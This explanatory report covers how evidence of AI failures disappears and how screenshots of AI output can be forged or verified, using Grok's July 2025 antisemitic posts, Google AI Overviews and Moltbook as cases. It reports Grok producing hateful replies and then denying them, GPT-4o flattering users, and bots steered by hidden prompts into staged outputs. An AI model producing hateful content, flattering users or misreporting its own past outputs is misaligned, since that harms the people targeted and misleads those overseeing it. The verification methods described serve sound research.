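# Preserving trustworthy evidence of AI failures after the developer deletes it

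## What is lost when a company removes a harmful AI output?

The evidence of an AI failure includes the text or image the system produced, the request that led to it, and the state of the system at the time. Researchers need these records to establish what happened, how often, and why. The company that runs the system normally controls all of them. It can take the output down, change the system so that nobody can reproduce the behaviour, and hold the only full log. Everyone else then has to rely on copies that someone made before the company removed the output.

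### Grok on X, July 2025

On 8 July 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, posted a series of antisemitic replies, some praising Adolf Hitler. Users prompt Grok by tagging its account in a public post, and it replies publicly. That day, Grok said a woman in a screenshot was "Cindy Steinberg", accused her of celebrating the deaths of white children in the Texas floods, and added a remark about her surname. A user then asked which twentieth-century historical figure would be best suited to deal with "this problem". CBS News quoted the start of Grok's reply: "To deal with such vile anti-white hate? Adolf Hitler, no question." In other posts, Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Semafor's *Elon Musk’s xAI deletes antisemitic Grok posts* (2025) also lists insults to the Polish president and a Turkish-language poem that threatened President Erdoğan.

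The posts did not stay up long. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025), an article for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, put Grok's first disavowal at about 6 p.m. Eastern time. At about 7 p.m., the Grok account posted a notice that xAI was "actively working to remove the inappropriate posts". CBS News reported that the Hitler reply was deleted before the disavowal. If both accounts are right, the reply was gone about an hour before xAI announced any removals, and a researcher who began copying posts when the notice appeared would have been too late to save it.

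Reporters therefore relied largely on screenshots taken by others. Wired's *Grok Is Spewing Antisemitic Garbage on X* (2025) drew on X users' screenshots of deleted posts and on one reply that was still live when the story came out. A day later, Associated Press' *Musk's AI company scrubs posts after Grok chatbot makes comments praising Hitler* (2025) said only that Grok "appeared to praise Hitler", and it cited screenshots as its source. xAI had already acknowledged the episode, but the agency hedged because xAI's notice did not specify which posts it meant.

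Grok gave conflicting answers when asked about its posts. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1146*, an entry in a public catalogue of reported AI failures, includes a CNBC story reporting that Grok denied having made the comments. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok makes antisemitic posts on X*, Grok later acknowledged them and described the "MechaHitler" post as a "sarcastic jab". Neither answer is evidence of what Grok posted, because a chatbot composes a plausible reply from the text it is given and does not look up its own past posts unless the software around it fetches them.

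xAI published its explanation late on the Friday. As Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) relates, the company blamed a code update that went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, fed the chatbot obsolete instructions, and ran for 16 hours. Nobody outside xAI could have known this, and nobody outside could check it. But one earlier output fits it badly. Wired reported that on Sunday 6 July, the day before the update, Grok had answered a question about who runs Hollywood with "Jewish executives". The update cannot have caused that reply. An outsider can raise the point only because somebody noted the Sunday post and its date.

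### How evidence disappears

Deleting a public post is the most visible case. X leaves a marker in the thread (Wired found "deleted by the Post author" where Grok's first reply had been), and other people's surrounding posts stay up. An outsider can see that a post was deleted, and often what question it answered.

Deleted posts are also missing from later research. *Asking Grok* (2026) covers 169,137 pairs of user prompts and Grok replies from March to May 2025, but had to exclude pairs in which either post could no longer be retrieved. *@GrokSet* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger dataset of nearly 1.1 million posts from March to early October 2025, a period that includes the July episode. An automatic classifier flagged 366 of Grok's replies, or 0.09%, as toxic and labelled none as a threat or an attack on an identity group. The researchers call their rate a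 lower bound because X may have removed the worst replies before they collected the data. Deletion may not fully explain why the classifier found no threats or identity attacks, since the researchers collected only a sample of conversations, at about half the usual rate in July, and a classifier can miss coded phrases such as "every damn time". To respect privacy, they released only the posts' identification numbers, so anyone who rebuilds the dataset will be missing any posts deleted since it was collected.

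A share link opens a page on the provider's site that shows a conversation a user chose to share. According to OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, a link from a personal account stops working when the user deletes the link, the conversation or the account. Visitors then get a "404 Not Found" error, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's sharing feature has privacy risks*. A mistyped address usually produces the same error, so the dead page does not show that a conversation ever existed. Anyone who had already continued the conversation in their own account keeps a private copy. Even a live link has weaknesses as evidence, because the user can update what it shows or limit it to a single response without the messages that led up to it.

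Outsiders see even less when a search feature stops answering. In January 2026 the Guardian reported that Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above the search results, gave misleading ranges for liver tests. Google then switched the summaries off for two queries. Gizmodo ran both and found only excerpts from ordinary results. The absence of a summary today doesn't show whether one appeared last week, and Thurrott's *Google Turns Off Some AI Overviews Following Reports of “Dangerous” Medical Information* quotes a Google spokesperson declining to comment on individual removals. However, Android Authority pointed out that Google had acted on specific phrases and not on health searches in general, so researchers could still test similar queries.

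A company can also leave every old output in place but change the model. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) recounts how OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025, after a week of complaints that it flattered users excessively. Chats saved that week still show what the model wrote, but nobody outside OpenAI can now test that version to measure how often it flattered users, or which ones. xAI moved from Grok 3 to Grok 4 on 9 July, the day after the Hitler posts, though Czopek notes that the company had already planned the change.

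Smaller changes have the same effect and are harder to notice. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) points out that a company can edit a chatbot's standing instructions at any time without users seeing the change. Sometimes, though, a company removes only the button for a feature. xAI did this with Grok's "Fun Mode" in December 2024, and *Just Asking Questions* (2025), a study that tested the mode, reports that users could still turn it on by typing a request.

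Outsiders never had access to a company's chat logs, so they see no change when the logs are deleted. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* states that a chat disappears from a user's account as soon as the user deletes it, and that the company schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days unless it has already separated the chat from the user's identity or must keep it for security or legal reasons. OpenAI may hold "temporary" chats for up to 30 days. A user who deletes a disturbing conversation and seeks advice two months later may therefore find that no copy survives. Users keep the chats they don't delete indefinitely, which makes them the most dependable keepers of private chats outside the company.

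### What makes a record trustworthy

If someone presented a screenshot of Grok's Hitler reply today, its value as evidence would depend on several properties, and a record can have one without the others.

*Authenticity* means that the record is what its holder says it is, an output that this system produced at this time. The Grok account publishes the chatbot's replies, but xAI's staff also used it to post the removal notice and the apology, so a post from the account is not necessarily the model's output. The time can also be ambiguous. Burke (2025), in *Musk's Grok chatbot at the center of antisemitic scandal*, a report for the German broadcaster DW, dated xAI's notice to Wednesday, while Czopek dated it to Tuesday evening. Both can be right, because 7 p.m. in New York was 1 a.m. the next day in Berlin, so a record needs to include the time zone.

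*Integrity* means that the record has not changed since somebody captured it. Archivists call this fixity and usually check it with a hash, a short fingerprint that software computes from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and altering a single pixel gives a different one. With a good modern method, nobody can in practice construct a second file with the same hash. If the person who took the screenshot wrote down its hash on 8 July 2025, anyone can recompute the hash now and check whether the file has changed. Saving the picture in another format changes the hash even if the image looks identical. A hash carries no information about what happened before someone computed it, so it cannot be used to tell a forged Grok reply from a real one.

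*Completeness* means something different for a single output than for an incident. A complete record of an output includes the whole exchange and its settings. The meaning of the Hitler reply, for example, depends on what "this problem" referred to. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) took the phrase to mean Jewish people and reported that the question appeared under a post by Andrew Torba, founder of the far-right network Gab. The Houston news site Chron, in an opening paragraph that the AI Incident Database reproduces, described a question related to the floods. The thread above the question might show which reading is right, but a picture of only the question and answer cannot.

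The evidence of an incident is complete if it includes all the outputs or a fair sample of them. Reports of the Grok deletions give only vague amounts. CBS News wrote that xAI's team had deleted "several" posts, the AI Incident Database that X had deleted "some", and NPR that "many" were gone. Wired did give a total for Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that went wrong in a similar way on Twitter in 2016: more than 95,000 tweets in under a day. Without such a total for Grok, nobody outside the company can work out how rare the Hitler reply was among its posts that afternoon.

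*Provenance* is the documentation of where a record came from and what people have done to it. A reader who finds the quotation in the AI Incident Database can trace it to Wired's article and then to "X users", but no further because the article does not name them. The narrower term *chain of custody* means a log of who held the record, when, and what they did with it. Suppose a user captured the reply at 5.30 p.m. and emailed the file to a reporter at 5.50, and the reporter cropped out a bystander's name before publishing. Without a log containing a dated entry for each step, this routine edit would look like tampering to a critic who discovered it a year later.

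### What a full record would hold

The table sets out a full record of one output, again for the Hitler reply.

| Part of the record | What it would be here | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The user's question | The user, X, and anyone who copied the thread |
| Earlier turns | The posts above the question, and any others that the software passed to the model | The thread is public while it stays up; **only xAI** knows which posts reached the model |
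| System instructions | The standing text that steered the model at that minute | **Only xAI**, apart from what it publishes |
| Model version | The exact build behind the name "Grok 3" | **Only xAI** |
| Settings | For instance, how much chance entered the choice of words, and whether search was on | **Only xAI** |
| Time | The post's public timestamp, and the entry in the server log | Anyone who copied the timestamp; **only xAI** has the log |
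| Account | The accounts that asked and answered | Public on X; in a private chat, only the user and the company |
| Output | The full reply with any images | xAI, and anyone who copied it |

An outsider with a good copy of the public parts can show that Grok gave the reply, but explaining why it did requires the parts that only xAI holds. NPR linked the episode to a line in Grok's published instructions about not shying away from politically incorrect claims. Musk blamed users, writing on 9 July that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". xAI's statement two days later named three other lines that the update had added, including one about replying "just like a human". The company had identified them through experiments that included ablations, in which parts of a system are removed to see what changes. Only someone with the whole system can run these experiments. The three explanations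 differ on the cause, and the public record contains too little evidence to choose between them.

### Why companies remove outputs

Companies often have good reason to take an output down. NPR traced what appears to be the same video of the woman in the screenshot to a TikTok post from 2021, four years before the floods, and the X account that Grok tagged seems to have had nothing to do with her. While Grok's post stayed up, it exposed people to abuse over something they had not done. A wrong range for a liver test can mislead the next patient who searches for it, and its value to researchers doesn't justify leaving it up.

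Companies also face legal pressure to remove harmful outputs. Associated Press noted that EU law requires social media platforms to protect users or face heavy fines, and Poland's digital minister said he would report Grok to the European Commission. A Turkish criminal court ordered a ban on the chatbot on 9 July. Some material should be removed whatever is lost. Masnick and Bode, who write the technology blog Techdirt, report that Grok made sexualised images of real people without their consent around the turn of 2026. Some of the images showed children and may have been illegal to create.

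Deleting an output can also spare a company embarrassment and possibly liability, and outsiders can't tell the motive from the deletion alone. xAI did not answer questions from PolitiFact, NPR or Wired. Almost all the good reasons for deletion justify ending public access but still allow the company to keep a restricted copy. The main exception is privacy, because a user who deletes a chat generally wants it destroyed. When the concern is victims or the law, a company can remove evidence from public view and still provide it to someone entitled to examine it. Some of the arrests over Grok's images of children began with reports that X had sent to NCMEC, the US clearing house for such material. The European Commission has since ordered X to keep its records on Grok.

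## How do fabricated screenshots arise, and what harm do they do?

Outsiders' evidence of Grok's July 2025 posts is mostly screenshots. Nothing in a screenshot ties it to the company's server. A fake one takes little skill to make and can look exactly like a real one. People may believe the system produced something it never did, or stop believing real screenshots because they know how easy they are to fake.

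### Four things that look alike

The most familiar kind of fake is an *edited or generated image*. Someone changes the words in a real screenshot with an image editor, or makes the whole picture with a template or an image generator. The AI system never produced the text, and no browser ever displayed it.

*Altered page text* is a forgery made before the screenshot is taken. A web browser holds its own copy of the page it displays, and the developer tools in desktop browsers let users edit that copy. A forger can ask a chatbot an ordinary question, type a shocking answer over the real one and take a screenshot. The company's server still has the original answer, and reloading the page normally brings it back. But the screenshot is an unedited image of the forger's screen, with the right fonts and spacing, so a search for signs of image editing will probably find nothing.

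In a *staged output*, the model really produced the words, but the screenshot leaves out the instructions that led to them. A user can tell a chatbot to answer the next question with a particular sentence, then share only the question and the answer. Daily Dot describes an X user who posted screenshots showing how they had directed their bot to publish a plan to "overthrow humanity" on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. If the user hadn't shared those instructions, readers would have seen only the plan, and the bot's logs would have confirmed that the bot posted it.

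A *misleading crop* shows only real output that nobody steered, but it omits a part that changes the meaning. The New York Times' *Google's A.I. Search Errors Cause a Furor Online* (2024) describes a Google answer with an instruction in bold type to clean washing machines with "chlorine bleach and white vinegar", a combination that can create chlorine gas. The instructions in smaller type were to clean with one and then the other. A screenshot of only the bold line would look like an instruction to mix the two.

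Edited images and altered pages are inauthentic because they show output the system did not produce. Staged outputs and misleading crops are authentic but incomplete. A company may therefore respond to a screenshot with "our system never produced that" or "you have left out the context", and these objections call for different evidence. A staged output may also document a real failure. If a chatbot writes a threat on request when it should refuse, the request is part of the evidence, and hiding it misrepresents a weak safeguard as spontaneous malice.

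### Why people share screenshots

Most people who share a screenshot are not trying to deceive. *Why People Share Social Media Screenshots* (Zaki, Nelson and Weigle, 2026) identified six reasons for sharing screenshots of social media posts: to carry a post to another platform, to keep evidence in case the author deletes it, to put several posts in one image, to make a joke, to add marks or comments, and to discuss a post without giving its author more views and notifications. The researchers worked from examples and did not survey users, so the study does not show how common each reason is.

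Several of these honest habits help forgers. Facebook shows only a bare preview of a link to X, so users post a picture instead, and their readers get used to seeing posts without a link. People also take screenshots of screenshots. Zaki and colleagues found a Facebook post containing a picture of an Instagram post, which contained a picture of a tweet. Each step makes the original harder to trace. Readers are also used to seeing crops, highlights and blacked-out names, so signs of editing may not make them suspicious.

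A fake post can circulate only as a picture, since nobody can quote or reply to a post that never existed. Jokes are a particular problem because some readers may miss them. After Microsoft's global outage in July 2024, a fake tweet attributed to Southwest Airlines went viral, and readers who didn't know about the airline's outdated computers might have taken it for a real announcement. Other fakes harm the people they name. Natalia Solenkova, a Florida doctor, faced significant online harassment because of a fabricated tweet in which she supposedly said she would not regret her COVID-19 vaccine even if it killed her.

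If a screenshot of a public post has no link, that is a reason to look for the original, but a missing link is a much weaker clue for private chats and search results. A genuine screenshot of a chatbot's answer usually has no public page behind it unless the user created a share link, and a generated search summary may differ for the next person who types the same query.

### Google's AI Overviews, May 2024

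The best-known dispute over fake AI screenshots began when Google added AI-generated summaries, called AI Overviews, to US search results. Quartz dates the launch to 14 May 2024 and reports that users began sharing strange answers about a week later. On 22 May, an X user posted a summary for the query "cheese not sticking to pizza" that recommended adding "about 1/8 cup" of nontoxic glue to the sauce. Another summary recommended eating at least one small rock a day.

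Both answers were real. In a blog post on 30 May, Google's head of search, Liz Reid, cited them as examples of what had gone wrong. The glue advice came from a discussion forum, and Proof News' *Lessons From Google's AI Mistakes* reports that somebody traced it to a 2013 Reddit comment with very similar wording. The rocks answer came from a satirical article that a geological software company had republished on its website. Hardly anyone had asked Google how many rocks to eat, so there was little serious text for the system to find. Outsiders also confirmed the rocks answer. Platformer's *Google's AI search setback* reports that its writer got it in his own test, and Roytburg (2024), in *The 'Google bombing' 2000s trend is back*, quotes a similar reply to a reporter's query.

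Google disputed other screenshots. Its spokeswoman Lara Levin told the New York Times that the company had seen examples "that were doctored or that we couldn't reproduce". In a later post, Reid wrote that people had widely shared "a large number of faked screenshots", and that answers about leaving dogs in cars, smoking while pregnant, and depression "never appeared".

By then, the press had repeated some of them. The screenshot about depression showed Google suggesting a jump off the Golden Gate Bridge and crediting a Reddit user. The New York Times first reported it as real, then published a correction on 24 May and rewrote the passage to describe a manipulated screenshot. Quartz covered Reid's post but still presented the bridge answer as a real AI Overviews suggestion, shortly before quoting her denial. Tangermann's article for the news site Futurism, *Google Admits Its AI Search Feature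 Is a Dumpster Fire*, also listed it among the real answers. Neither the Quartz article nor the Futurism article shows a correction. Neowin, a technology news site, repeated the answer that it is "always safe" to leave a dog in a hot car, which seemed to be based on the lyrics of a fictional Beatles song.

| Answer in the screenshot | Google's position | Evidence from outside Google |
|---|---|---|
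| Eat rocks | Real | Platformer got the answer; Roytburg quotes a similar one |
| Put glue on pizza | Real | A Reddit comment with very similar wording |
| Jump off the Golden Gate Bridge | Fake, never appeared | None in the New York Times' correction, which cites Google |
| Leave a dog in a hot car | Never appeared | None in Neowin's report, which cites an X post |
| Barack Obama was the first Muslim president | Not mentioned in Reid's post | Screenshots on X, according to the New York Times |

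### Why outsiders could not check the denial

In its correction, The New York Times wrote, "That result was faked, a Google spokeswoman said." The newspaper offered no other evidence. Google had an obvious interest in the answer, and only Google could have a full record of which summaries its system had shown. The claim that an answer "never appeared" covers every search by every user since the launch. Only complete logs could establish that, and Reid's post included no extract from them and no explanation of how the company had searched them.

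Levin's phrase also combined two different findings: that a screenshot was doctored and that its result couldn't be reproduced. A genuine screenshot can be impossible to reproduce. Proof News received a screenshot of a summary for "Cost of commuting SF bay area" that put the answer at $16 to $25 per hour, which was a gig worker's pay. When the reporter ran the same search, Google returned a different wrong answer, $12,650.56 a year. If Google's staff had tried that query, they could honestly have said that they couldn't reproduce the first answer.

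Reid advised anyone who saw a suspicious screenshot to run the search themselves. This works when the answer comes up again, as the rocks answer did for Platformer. When it doesn't, the test is close to useless, because Google was changing the system at the time. Her own post announced new limits on summaries for health queries, presumably including those about smoking in pregnancy and about depression. The New York Times' *Google Rolls Back A.I. Search Feature After Flubs and Flaws* (2024) reports that when the newspaper tried six queries the next day that Google had used to demonstrate the feature, only one still consistently produced a summary. The marketing firm BrightEdge estimated that the share of searches with a summary fell from 84% to 15%, though Google disputed the figures and said the firm's queries were unrepresentative.

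Reid's test could be badly misleading, as the glue answer shows. By 12 June, according to Roytburg, reporters at Fortune got no summary from various searches about pizza, cheese and glue. Someone who relied on those searches alone would have concluded that the most famous real screenshot of the episode was fake. The Verge had recently got the glue advice from a differently worded question, so the result also depended on the exact query.

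Google's denial is still probably right. Reid admitted in the same post that two very embarrassing answers were real, which a company that wanted to deny everything would be unlikely to do. A false denial would also have been risky, since another user might have recorded the same answer. Platformer, which was harshly critical of the launch, agreed that many of the most viral screenshots were fake, though it did not explain how it knew. This evidence is still weaker than the logs would be, so a researcher who files the bridge answer as "fake" should add that the finding came from Google.

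The real answers had made the false ones believable. Platformer observed that once Google had recommended eating rocks, "almost any search result shared on social media seems plausible enough". The New York Times described users competing to share the most outlandish response, and some of them doctored results to do it. The fakes also resembled the system's real failures. Mistaking song lyrics for veterinary advice would have been the same sort of error as mistaking The Onion for nutritional advice, so a reader who understood the technology had no particular reason to reject a summary that did so.

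### Moltbook and the false Claude ban

Moltbook, which launched on 28 January 2026, supposedly let only AI agents post, while humans watched. Within days, screenshots of agents discussing private, encrypted channels had produced headlines about machines plotting against humanity. *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (Kahn, 2026) reports that when a researcher traced the three most viral screenshots of these discussions, two led to human accounts marketing AI messaging apps and the third showed a post that did not exist.

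The first two are closer to staged outputs than to forged images, because the posts were on the site but people with a product to sell were apparently behind them. Other people were also misled about who was posting. MIT Technology Review found that a Moltbook post shared by OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy was fake, according to Business Today (2026). Schneier on Security's *On Moltbook* (2026) quotes the magazine's conclusion that people posing as bots had written many of the viral comments, and that even the bots' own posts were "more puppetry than autonomy".

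Comparing a screenshot with the live Moltbook site would not have settled whether a post was authentic. Fortune (2026) reported that Gal Nagli of the security firm Wiz obtained credentials that would have let him post as any agent on the site. He could also edit any existing post. The live page could therefore show that a post was on the site, but not that an agent had written it or that its text was unchanged.

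Another fake concerned Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. A viral post on X claimed that the company had banned a user, and the supposed notice said it had also reported them to the authorities. Anthropic denied the message was real, according to BleepingComputer's *Anthropic*. As with AI Overviews, the denial came from the company concerned, but outsiders have a better chance of checking this one because other users Anthropic has suspended can compare the wording with the notices they received.

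Real suspension notices also circulate as screenshots. Pato Molina, chief technology officer of the Argentine financial company Belo, said that Anthropic had shut down more than 60 of the firm's Claude accounts without warning, and posted a picture of the message. NDTV reports that access was later restored and the suspension was deemed a false positive. A reader who had just learned that the other notice was fake might reasonably have doubted Molina's too.

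### How common are fakes?

Nobody appears to have published a reliable rate for fake screenshots of AI output. Google reported a "very large number" of fakes but gave no figure, and it could not have calculated one from its search logs alone because fakes circulate on other companies' platforms. The Decoder's *Google admits flaws in its "AI overviews"* exaggerated the claim, reporting that Google had said "most" of the shared screenshots were fake, which Reid's post does not say.

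The other available numbers don't show how common fabricated screenshots are. One of the three Moltbook screenshots showed a post that did not exist, but the researcher had picked them because they were viral. Proof News collected about two dozen bad AI Overviews and checked them to keep out fakes, but did not report how many it had rejected. Reid also wrote that fewer than one in 7 million unique queries with a summary had produced a violation of Google's content policies. That figure counts only real answers that broke Google's own policies, and many absurd answers presumably break none.

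To measure what share of screenshots are fake, researchers would need a fair sample of those in circulation and a way to tell real ones from fakes. For private chats and search summaries, telling them apart would often require the company's logs. Viral screenshots would make a poor sample because the most outrageous answers spread furthest, and a forger can make an answer as outrageous as they like. Fakes could therefore be much more common among famous screenshots than among all the screenshots that users post.

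There also seems to be no published test of how well people can tell real screenshots of chatbot answers from forged ones. The episodes above show that professional journalists have been fooled, but not how often. Tests with edited images would reveal little about screenshots of pages whose text was changed before capture, since those need not contain any visual flaw.

### Dismissing a true record as fake

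The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit liars get from public awareness of fakes. Once people know that convincing fakes exist, someone caught by a real recording can call it fabricated and hope that enough people believe it. Their example was deepfakes (realistic synthetic video or audio), but the argument applies at least as well to screenshots, which are far easier to forge.

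In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2025) used five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults to test whether politicians gain support by falsely dismissing reports of real scandals as misinformation. Participants read or watched reports of real political scandals, followed by hypothetical responses from the politician. Some responses stressed that it was hard to know what was true, while others tried to rally supporters against the politician's opponents. Both kinds of false claim raised support for the politician across party lines, and both worked better than apologising or staying silent. The claims were effective against written reports but largely failed against video.

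It is unclear whether people would treat a screenshot of a chatbot more like video or more like text. They may treat it as direct evidence, as they do video, because it is an image. But its content is text, which most people know is easy to change. The experiments also measured support for politicians, to whom many participants already had some loyalty, and did not test companies. However, a company usually has an advantage over a politician, because a private chat may have no record outside the user's account and the company's servers, while other witnesses may have heard what a politician said.

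In the clearest case of a company discounting records of its AI's output, a Google spokesperson described many of the examples in the Guardian's January 2026 report on Google's AI health summaries as "incomplete screenshots", according to Search Engine Journal. The spokesperson added that, as far as the company could tell, the summaries linked to reputable sources and recommended seeking expert advice. According to EMARKETER's *AI Overviews stumble on some health queries*, the examples included a summary that wrongly listed the Pap test as a test for vaginal cancer, and another that advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods, which could leave them short of calories during treatment.

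Google objected that the screenshots were incomplete, not that they were forged. The objection may have been fair, because cropping can remove a warning or a link, but Google was better placed than the newspaper to supply whatever was missing. Google later removed the liver-test summaries, which suggests that it took some of the examples seriously, though removing them was not an admission that they were wrong.

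Users can also dismiss true events without the company's help. At the end of March 2026, Anthropic accidentally released some of the internal source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. A post on X claimed the leak was an April Fools' joke, using a picture that looked like a Claude blog entry and ended mid-sentence. Lead Stories could not find a source for the text, and the picture appeared to be fake (*Leak of Anthropic's "Claude Code" Source Code*, 2026). Anthropic confirmed on 2 April that the leak was real and blamed human error. This admission was persuasive because it embarrassed the company. A company's claim that a damaging screenshot is fake serves its own interests, so it needs more support.

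Companies may be tempted to dismiss genuine screenshots as fake. The programmer Simon Willison wrote on his blog, in *Some goofy results from 'AI Overviews' in Google Search*, that he had heard of AI providers using the term "screenshot attacks" internally for bugs whose biggest risk is that somebody will take an embarrassing picture. This is hearsay, and it would show only that companies plan for bad publicity, not that they lie about it. There does not seem to be a well-documented case in which an AI company called a screenshot of its system's output forged and somebody then proved it genuine. But such cases would be hard to discover, because a user cannot refute a false denial with the screenshot alone, and the proof would often be in the company's own logs.

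## Can a screenshot be checked once the original is gone?

A screenshot of a deleted post usually shows the account name, the time and the text, which a researcher can use to search for other traces of the post. Even one trace that the person who shared the screenshot doesn't control can show that the post existed. Private chats leave fewer traces, so checking a screenshot of one depends mostly on what the user has kept. Researchers can also ask the AI system the same question again, but the result is easy to misread because answers vary by chance and the system may have changed since.

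### Searching for other traces

The first step is to copy out the account name, the displayed time and the text. *Web Archives for Verifying Attribution in Twitter Screenshots* (Zaki, Nelson and Weigle, 2025) describes a program that does this automatically. The program converts the picture to text, takes the first word beginning with "@" as the account name, and treats everything between the name and the time as the post. Its reported accuracy on 4,504 screenshots of single posts was 100% for the time and 91% for the account name. Some screenshots lack the details needed for a search, because X can cut a long account name short or show a relative time such as "1d" (one day ago), which helps only if the holder remembers when they took the screenshot.

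Screenshots of exchanges with Grok are harder for software to recognise because they contain at least two posts from two accounts. Farris and Nelson (2024) tested a similar program on 75 screenshots in *Categorizing Social Media Screenshots for Identifying Author Misattribution*. It recognised 98% of the single posts but only 72% of the screenshots with several posts by several people, of which there were just 18. A person can interpret one such screenshot by eye, so the lower rate matters mainly to someone with thousands to check.

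The post may still be up, so the next step is to search the live web. X's advanced search can list one account's posts that contain a given word between two dates. In a guide for the journalism network GIJN, Shayan Sardarizadeh of BBC Monitoring made a fake BBC post about President Biden resigning, then showed that the real account had posted nothing containing "Biden" for weeks around the displayed date. A reverse image search may also turn up an existing fact-check of the image. Bradford and Nelson (2022) wrote software that sends a post's text to Google, Snopes and Reuters. Farris and Nelson report that it works best with only the first 50 characters.

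Parts of a deleted post can survive on other pages. Replies often repeat its words, and an article that linked to it still contains its web address. News sites also embed posts, displaying them inside articles. Jones (2021) explains in *Embedded Tweets From @realDonaldTrump* that embeds don't break when the original disappears but can be faked. The article's page normally carries its own copy of the words, and whoever runs the site can edit it. Embeds may become rarer, because X's developer terms now forbid showing its content "within an iframe, inline frame, or any similar embedding mechanism", according to Duong (2025) in *X forbids displaying content on the web*.

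A researcher can also look for a copy of the post in web archives. The best known, the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, files its snapshots by web address. The address of an X post consists of the account name and a long post number. A screenshot shows the name but almost never the number. However, X builds the number from the time of posting, so a researcher can estimate it.

### Dating an X post from its number

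WS-DL's *Reverse TweetedAt* (2026), on the blog of Old Dominion's web archiving group, gives the layout. In binary, a post number has 64 digits, or bits: one unused, 41 for the time in milliseconds, 10 for the machine that issued the number, and 12 for a running count. Shifting the number right by 22 bits drops the machine and the count and leaves the time, which X measures from a moment in November 2010. Adding a constant converts this to the usual computer clock, which starts in 1970:

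**milliseconds since 1 January 1970, UTC = (post number shifted right by 22 bits) + 1288834974657**

For example, shifting the post ID 2008444770071298397 right by 22 bits, which is the same as dividing by 4,194,304 and ignoring the remainder, gives 478,850,548,284. Adding the constant gives 1,767,685,522,941 milliseconds, or 6 January 2026 at 07:45:22 UTC. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) links to this post, by X's head of product, and gives the same date. In California, X would have displayed the time as 11:45 p.m. on 5 January, so two genuine screenshots of the same post can show different dates.

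Running the formula backwards converts the time shown in a screenshot into the first digits of the post's number. WS-DL's example is a deleted post by the Canadian politician Randy Hillier, which a screenshot dates to 9:41 p.m. on 19 February 2022. The Wayback Machine listed 42,053 captures of posts from his account, too many to open. The screenshot doesn't show a time zone, so the group allowed 26 hours on either side, the largest gap between any two time zones. X's post numbers are based on UTC, so 14 hours before and 12 hours after would be enough. Every number in the group's window starts with 1494 or 1495, which narrowed the list to 629 captures. The real post's number gives 02:41 UTC on 20 February, which matches the screenshot if the person who took it was on US Eastern time.

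The calculation can expose a careless forgery. If the number corresponds to 07:45 UTC, a screenshot can show 2:45 a.m. in New York or 1:15 p.m. in India, but 7:20 doesn't match any time zone. A matching time proves little, because a forger can choose a time and calculate a number to fit. The number also contains no information about the words or the account, so nobody can use it to tell a reply that Grok generated from a notice that an xAI employee typed. It becomes useful evidence when it also appears somewhere the forger doesn't control, such as an archive or a newspaper's link.

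### When the search finds nothing

Zaki and colleagues searched the Wayback Machine for the posts shown in 1,571 of their screenshots. Only 69 of the posts had a snapshot that the researchers could read, and five more had snapshots that would not replay. The program found 64 of the 69 and produced no false matches, so a match is strong evidence that the account posted something very similar. The program accepted any snapshot whose text overlapped at least 80% with the screenshot's, so a forger who added "not" to a real post could pass. A person still has to compare the two texts word by word.

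Failing to find a post in the archive is much weaker evidence. Most of the screenshots came from a collection that Farris and Nelson built largely by using software to capture posts at known addresses, so most of the posts were presumably real. If the archive holds only about 4% of real posts, the search fails for every fake and for 96% of the genuine ones. Someone who initially thought a screenshot equally likely to be real or fake should then raise their estimate that it is fake only from 50% to about 51%. If the archive held 90% of an account's posts, they should raise it to 91%. Sardarizadeh notes that archives regularly capture most major accounts, which is why the method works better for fake BBC posts than for a stranger's exchange with a chatbot.

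Researchers had better tools for checking screenshots of tweets until February 2023, when Twitter ended free access to its API, the interface through which outside software queries a service. One earlier checker, which Farris and Nelson describe, compared screenshots with Twitter's own records and reached 83% accuracy on a set of 100, but neither it nor the API could handle deleted posts. The greater loss was Politwoops, a public database of politicians' deleted tweets, which stopped working because of the change. When a fake post attributed to Congresswoman Marjorie Taylor Greene circulated in July 2022, FactCheck.org checked both her account and Politwoops. Because Politwoops tracked deletions, finding nothing there was evidence that she had not posted and deleted the message. No comparable public record seems to exist for the posts of AI accounts, including those that Grok's operators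 deleted in July 2025.

### The picture and the person who took it

The next step is to compare the screenshot with the site's interface on the date it was supposedly taken. WS-DL's *Exploring the Different Generations of Twitter/X's Tweet UI* (2025) dates changes to the site's design from 2007 to 2025. A heart replaced the star for liking a post in November 2015, the length limit rose from 140 to 280 characters in September 2017, and view counts appeared in December 2022. The design reflects when the screenshot was taken, even if the post is older. Jack Dorsey's first tweet, from 2006, appears in several designs in the archive, each matching the date of the snapshot. A heart under a 2014 post is therefore suspicious only if the holder says they took the screenshot before November 2015.

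An archived page is an unreliable template for this comparison. WS-DL found a snapshot from March 2023 that lacked a fact-checking note shown on the live post, and other snapshots that lacked replies or buttons. In one case, the Wayback Machine had rebuilt the post from stored data rather than from the original page. A correct layout also doesn't rule out forgery, because someone who alters the text in their browser keeps the site's real design. No similar dated guide seems to exist for chatbot app interfaces, so an investigator may have to collect other users' screenshots from the same week.

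The researcher should then ask the holder for the original image file, any link, and an export of the account's data. The original file may contain the time of capture and the type of device, which social media sites often strip out. A ChatGPT share link should begin with chatgpt.com/share/. If the user has deleted the link, a copy may survive elsewhere. Digital Digging's *ChatGPT Confessions gone?* (2025) reported finding 110,000 shared conversations in the Wayback Machine after OpenAI had removed nearly 50,000 from Google's results. According to OpenAI, a personal account's export also lists each shared link's identifier, along with the conversation's identifier and title. The user could edit the exported file, so it is better to watch them request it, or to watch them open the conversation and reload the page, which would undo any changes to the displayed text.

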